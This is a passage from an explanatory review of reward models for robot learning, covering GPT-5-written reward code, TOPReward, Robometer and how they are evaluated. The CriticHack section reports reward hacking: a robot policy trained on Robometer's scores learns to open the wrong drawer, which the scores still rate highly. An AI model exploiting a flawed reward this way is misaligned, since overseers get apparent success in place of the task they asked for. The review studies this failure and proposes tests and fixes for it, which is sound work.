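The comparison with experts somewhat favors the automated methods. They tried 20 rewards for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task, then kept the one that worked best with this learner. The experts' rewards came with the benchmarks, and nobody revised them for the test. When Lee and colleagues cut the number of candidates per round from eight to one, average success on the charger and package tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.20. The search also took a lot of computing, with 20 to 40 hours of graphics-processor time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

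The main limitation is that the reward code needs the simulator's exact record of where everything is. GPT-5's first reward for the charger included the term

2 × exp(−d / 0.05)

where d is the distance in metres between the charger and its final position in the socket. Once the arm has grasped the charger, this term is worth 0.27 points at 10 centimetres and 1.64 at 1 centimetre. The simulator knows d exactly, but a real robot has to estimate it from a camera image. The environment code also gave GPT-5 the precise definition of success. Automated reward writing therefore helps with finding a formula but does little about missing measurements.

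### The probability of "True"

A reward based on video doesn't need the exact positions. An earlier method, GVL, shuffled the frames from a robot's attempt and prompted a vision-language model to write a completion percentage for each. This worked poorly with freely available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected in *TOPReward* that those models could interpret the videos but were bad at producing numbers.

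TOPReward shows the model the video so far, states that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether this is true. Instead of asking the model for a number, it uses the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "True" as its next word as the reward. If that probability is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 0.6 at the end, the rewards are −4.6, −2.3 and −0.5. The method requires no labels or further training of the model.

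To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the values so that the lowest in each attempt becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The three rewards above become 0, 0.56 and 1. They can do this only after the attempt has finished. Even a failed attempt gets a 1 at its best moment, so they use the unscaled values to tell successes from failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 497 successful attempts at 113 tasks, measuring how closely the order of the predicted values matched the order of the frames. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL, TOPReward scored 0.94 out of 1 and GVL scored 0.32. But any value that increased with every frame would score 1. They acknowledge that frame order alone can't show whether a reward depends on the instruction, and they ran separate tests with wrong instructions.

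On a real robot arm, they used changes in the score to weight each step of a demonstration in imitation learning. On one of the harder tasks, the arm succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with seven for ordinary imitation. This shows that the scores can pick out useful parts of good demonstrations, which is easier than guiding a robot through its own mistakes.

### Why Robometer needs comparisons

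Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters specifically to provide rewards for robots. The labels for successful demonstrations take almost no work to produce, because frame t of a video with T frames gets a progress label of t/T. The labels for an eight-frame video are therefore 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.

These labels are rough even for a successful attempt, because they rise by 0.25 over two frames even if the robot stands still. For a failed attempt, they are wrong. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it on the last frame, the formula gives the drop a label of 1. Lowering the final label to 0.5 doesn't help, because the labels would still rise evenly through the drop. The right labels would go up and then down, and a person would have to draw that curve for each attempt, as people did in reward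 sketching.

Ranking a failed attempt below a successful one requires no such curve. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained Robometer to choose the better of two videos, and they built the pairs in three ways:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos show attempts at the same task, and the successful or more complete one wins.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction fits only one of the videos, and that one wins. The robot in the other video gets a progress label of 0, however well it performs its own task.
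- **Rewinding.** The program takes a successful video and plays part of it backwards, so that a robot seems to open a drawer and close it again. The normal video wins, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part.

Christiano and colleagues looked for step rewards whose totals would explain people's choices. In Robometer, one output of the network takes both videos and predicts which is better, while two others predict progress and success for each frame of the first video. The progress values don't have to total more for the chosen video, and the comparisons affect them only because all three outputs share a network. Robometer ranked attempts much less accurately when Liang and colleagues instead gave each video its own score and used the Bradley-Terry formula.

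The table shows what the comparisons contributed in scenes outside the training data. The ranking score measures how well a model orders failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | Match between progress and time, successful attempts | Ranking score | Final progress: successes minus failures |
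|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, so a model can learn what success looks like from evenly rising labels alone, but it learns much less about failure from them. Without ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%.

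### A million trajectories and very few human judges

The training data, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and human bodies. Some recordings are counted more than once. For example, 34,098 recordings of one two-armed robot became 216,911 trajectories, because each long task also counted as several shorter ones.

About 80% of the trajectories are expert demonstrations. Another 13%, or 140,299, come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. One mixed collection, RoboArena, has 12,379 trajectories, or 1.2% of the total, and people had scored how much of each task the robot completed. In another, a vision-language model had labelled attempts as successes or failures, and Liang and colleagues used a second model to remove doubtful cases.

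Most of the comparisons therefore come from a program, which makes each pair in a way that determines which video should win. Rewinding, which requires no judgement, was the most valuable of the three methods. Removing it lowered the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing either of the others lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.59.

Comparing whole attempts is still useful where nobody can label the steps, as the argument for preferences predicts. But that argument also assumes that people make the comparisons, and Robometer mostly doesn't use human comparisons. People still demonstrate tasks, describe them and sometimes label the outcome. Liang and colleagues also checked ten recordings from each source to find when the task was actually finished, which took about two minutes per source.

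Automatic comparisons work only when the right order is known in advance. A program can rank a finished task above an unfinished one, but it can't rank two successful robots by how gently they handled a cup. The backflips that Christiano and colleagues taught with human choices would also be hard to teach this way without existing videos of good ones.

Other systems also avoid human judges. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists 23 methods based on relative judgements, including some that learn from the order of frames and one that learns from a vision-language model's rankings. *DenseReward* (2026) creates artificial failures so it can label every frame with a reward that falls when the robot misses its grip or drops an object.

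### How much does Robometer help robots learn?

Liang and colleagues report a 14% improvement in rank correlation over the best existing reward models. This appears to be the rise in the ranking score from 0.50, for a model called RoboReward, to 0.64. They also report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative, but these figures come from three different uses:

| Use of Robometer | Success rate compared with the best alternative |
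|---|---|
| Training on a fixed set of good and bad attempts | 2.4 times |
| Training by trial and error on a real arm | 2.5 times |
| Choosing which recordings to imitate | 4.5 times |

The largest gain came from selecting data for imitation, not from rewarding a robot as it learned. The middle row is the closest test of a per-step reward. An arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table, and its existing policy succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. In a second task, putting toy corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

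The 2.5 figure is the average of the ratios for the two tasks, 1.5 and 3.5. Dividing the average success rates instead gives about 2.1. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the arm clearly improved. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to put the objects back.

In simulation, a version of Robometer trained on a smaller data set made learning two to four times as efficient as a sparse reward did on two new tasks. Robometer's dense reward reduced the practice needed but wasn't necessary for learning either task, since training with the sparse reward eventually reached nearly 100% success on both.

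Robometer and TOPReward each scored higher in their own developers' tests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, TOPReward scored 0.94 for matching the order of frames and Robometer scored 0.86. Liang and colleagues used different videos and a slightly different measure, and in their tests Robometer scored 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. Both teams ran TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The format of the question may matter, since Chen and colleagues found that putting it in the model's usual chat format could make TOPReward's results much worse.

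### Predicted progress that misleads the learner

A reward model can do well on recorded videos and still fail when a robot trains on its scores. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy trained only on rewards from a vision-language model with a general prompt never completed the task, even though the predicted reward rose during training. The model often signaled success before the task was done, and the policy learned to produce those false successes.

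Training on evenly rising labels also makes models overrate attempts that stall or go backwards, according to *Yuheng* (2026). The paper adds that models can struggle to recognize the important stages of an unfamiliar task, so it gives its own model reference images of those stages. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found that Robometer's judgments were almost perfect on one set of simulated tasks but worse on two others. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can miss rare kinds of failure, and that it can't detect a weak grip until the result is visible.

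In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to spot. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. Training made the arm open both the correct drawer and the wrong one more often. When they trained it on the simulator's own check instead, its success rate rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

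The earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty explains why. Under that policy, any kind of attempt that scores well above average becomes more common. The table applies the formula to the drawer task. For simplicity, it gives every attempt the average score for its outcome and sets the penalty strength, β, to 0.5, which produces roughly the right amount of change.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score | Share predicted by the formula | Share after training |
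|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer slightly below opening the correct one, but far above opening nothing. In most failures the arm opened nothing, so Robometer seemed good at separating success from failure overall. It had learned to recognize when a drawer opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward had the same fault, as did a version of the training that used Robometer's step-by-step progress predictions.

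The fault carried over to a real arm, which was tested in 120 trials after each kind of training. It opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's check, compared with 8% for the original policy. A person comparing videos would probably notice the wrong drawer immediately, which is a good reason to keep people involved even if they judge only a few attempts.

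Luo and colleagues propose a test to run before training. Someone labels 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, and the designer checks whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. The test correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies. In one, a cube-stacking task, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%.

They also found a fix, which is to have the simulator put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started after each attempt. Robometer then scores the new images, in which an arm that opened the wrong drawer appears to have done nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials. But the fix needs a simulator that can move objects back, a requirement that rewards based on video were supposed to remove.

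### What leading groups use

Robots can benefit from predicted progress without training directly on it. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used progress scores to choose among 60 recorded attempts at each of four real tasks, and the robots then imitated the best ones. This leaves less room to exploit errors in the scores, as when a reward model picks among finished mathematical solutions. *SOLE-R1* (2026) goes further and uses a video-language model's reasoning as the robot's only reward.

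Per-step rewards from models are not yet the norm for robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) reports that most robot learning systems still rely on a success signal at the end. Chen and colleagues say the same of two prominent real-world systems. People supplied the success signals for RL-100, and they labelled the outcome of each attempt for π*0.6, a 2025 system from the company Physical Intelligence. These examples don't establish what leading groups do with their 2026 robots.

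π*0.6 also shows that human verdicts and predicted progress can work together. Liang and colleagues note that it trains a value function to estimate how far the robot is from its goal. People judge each attempt once, and the network estimates progress within it.
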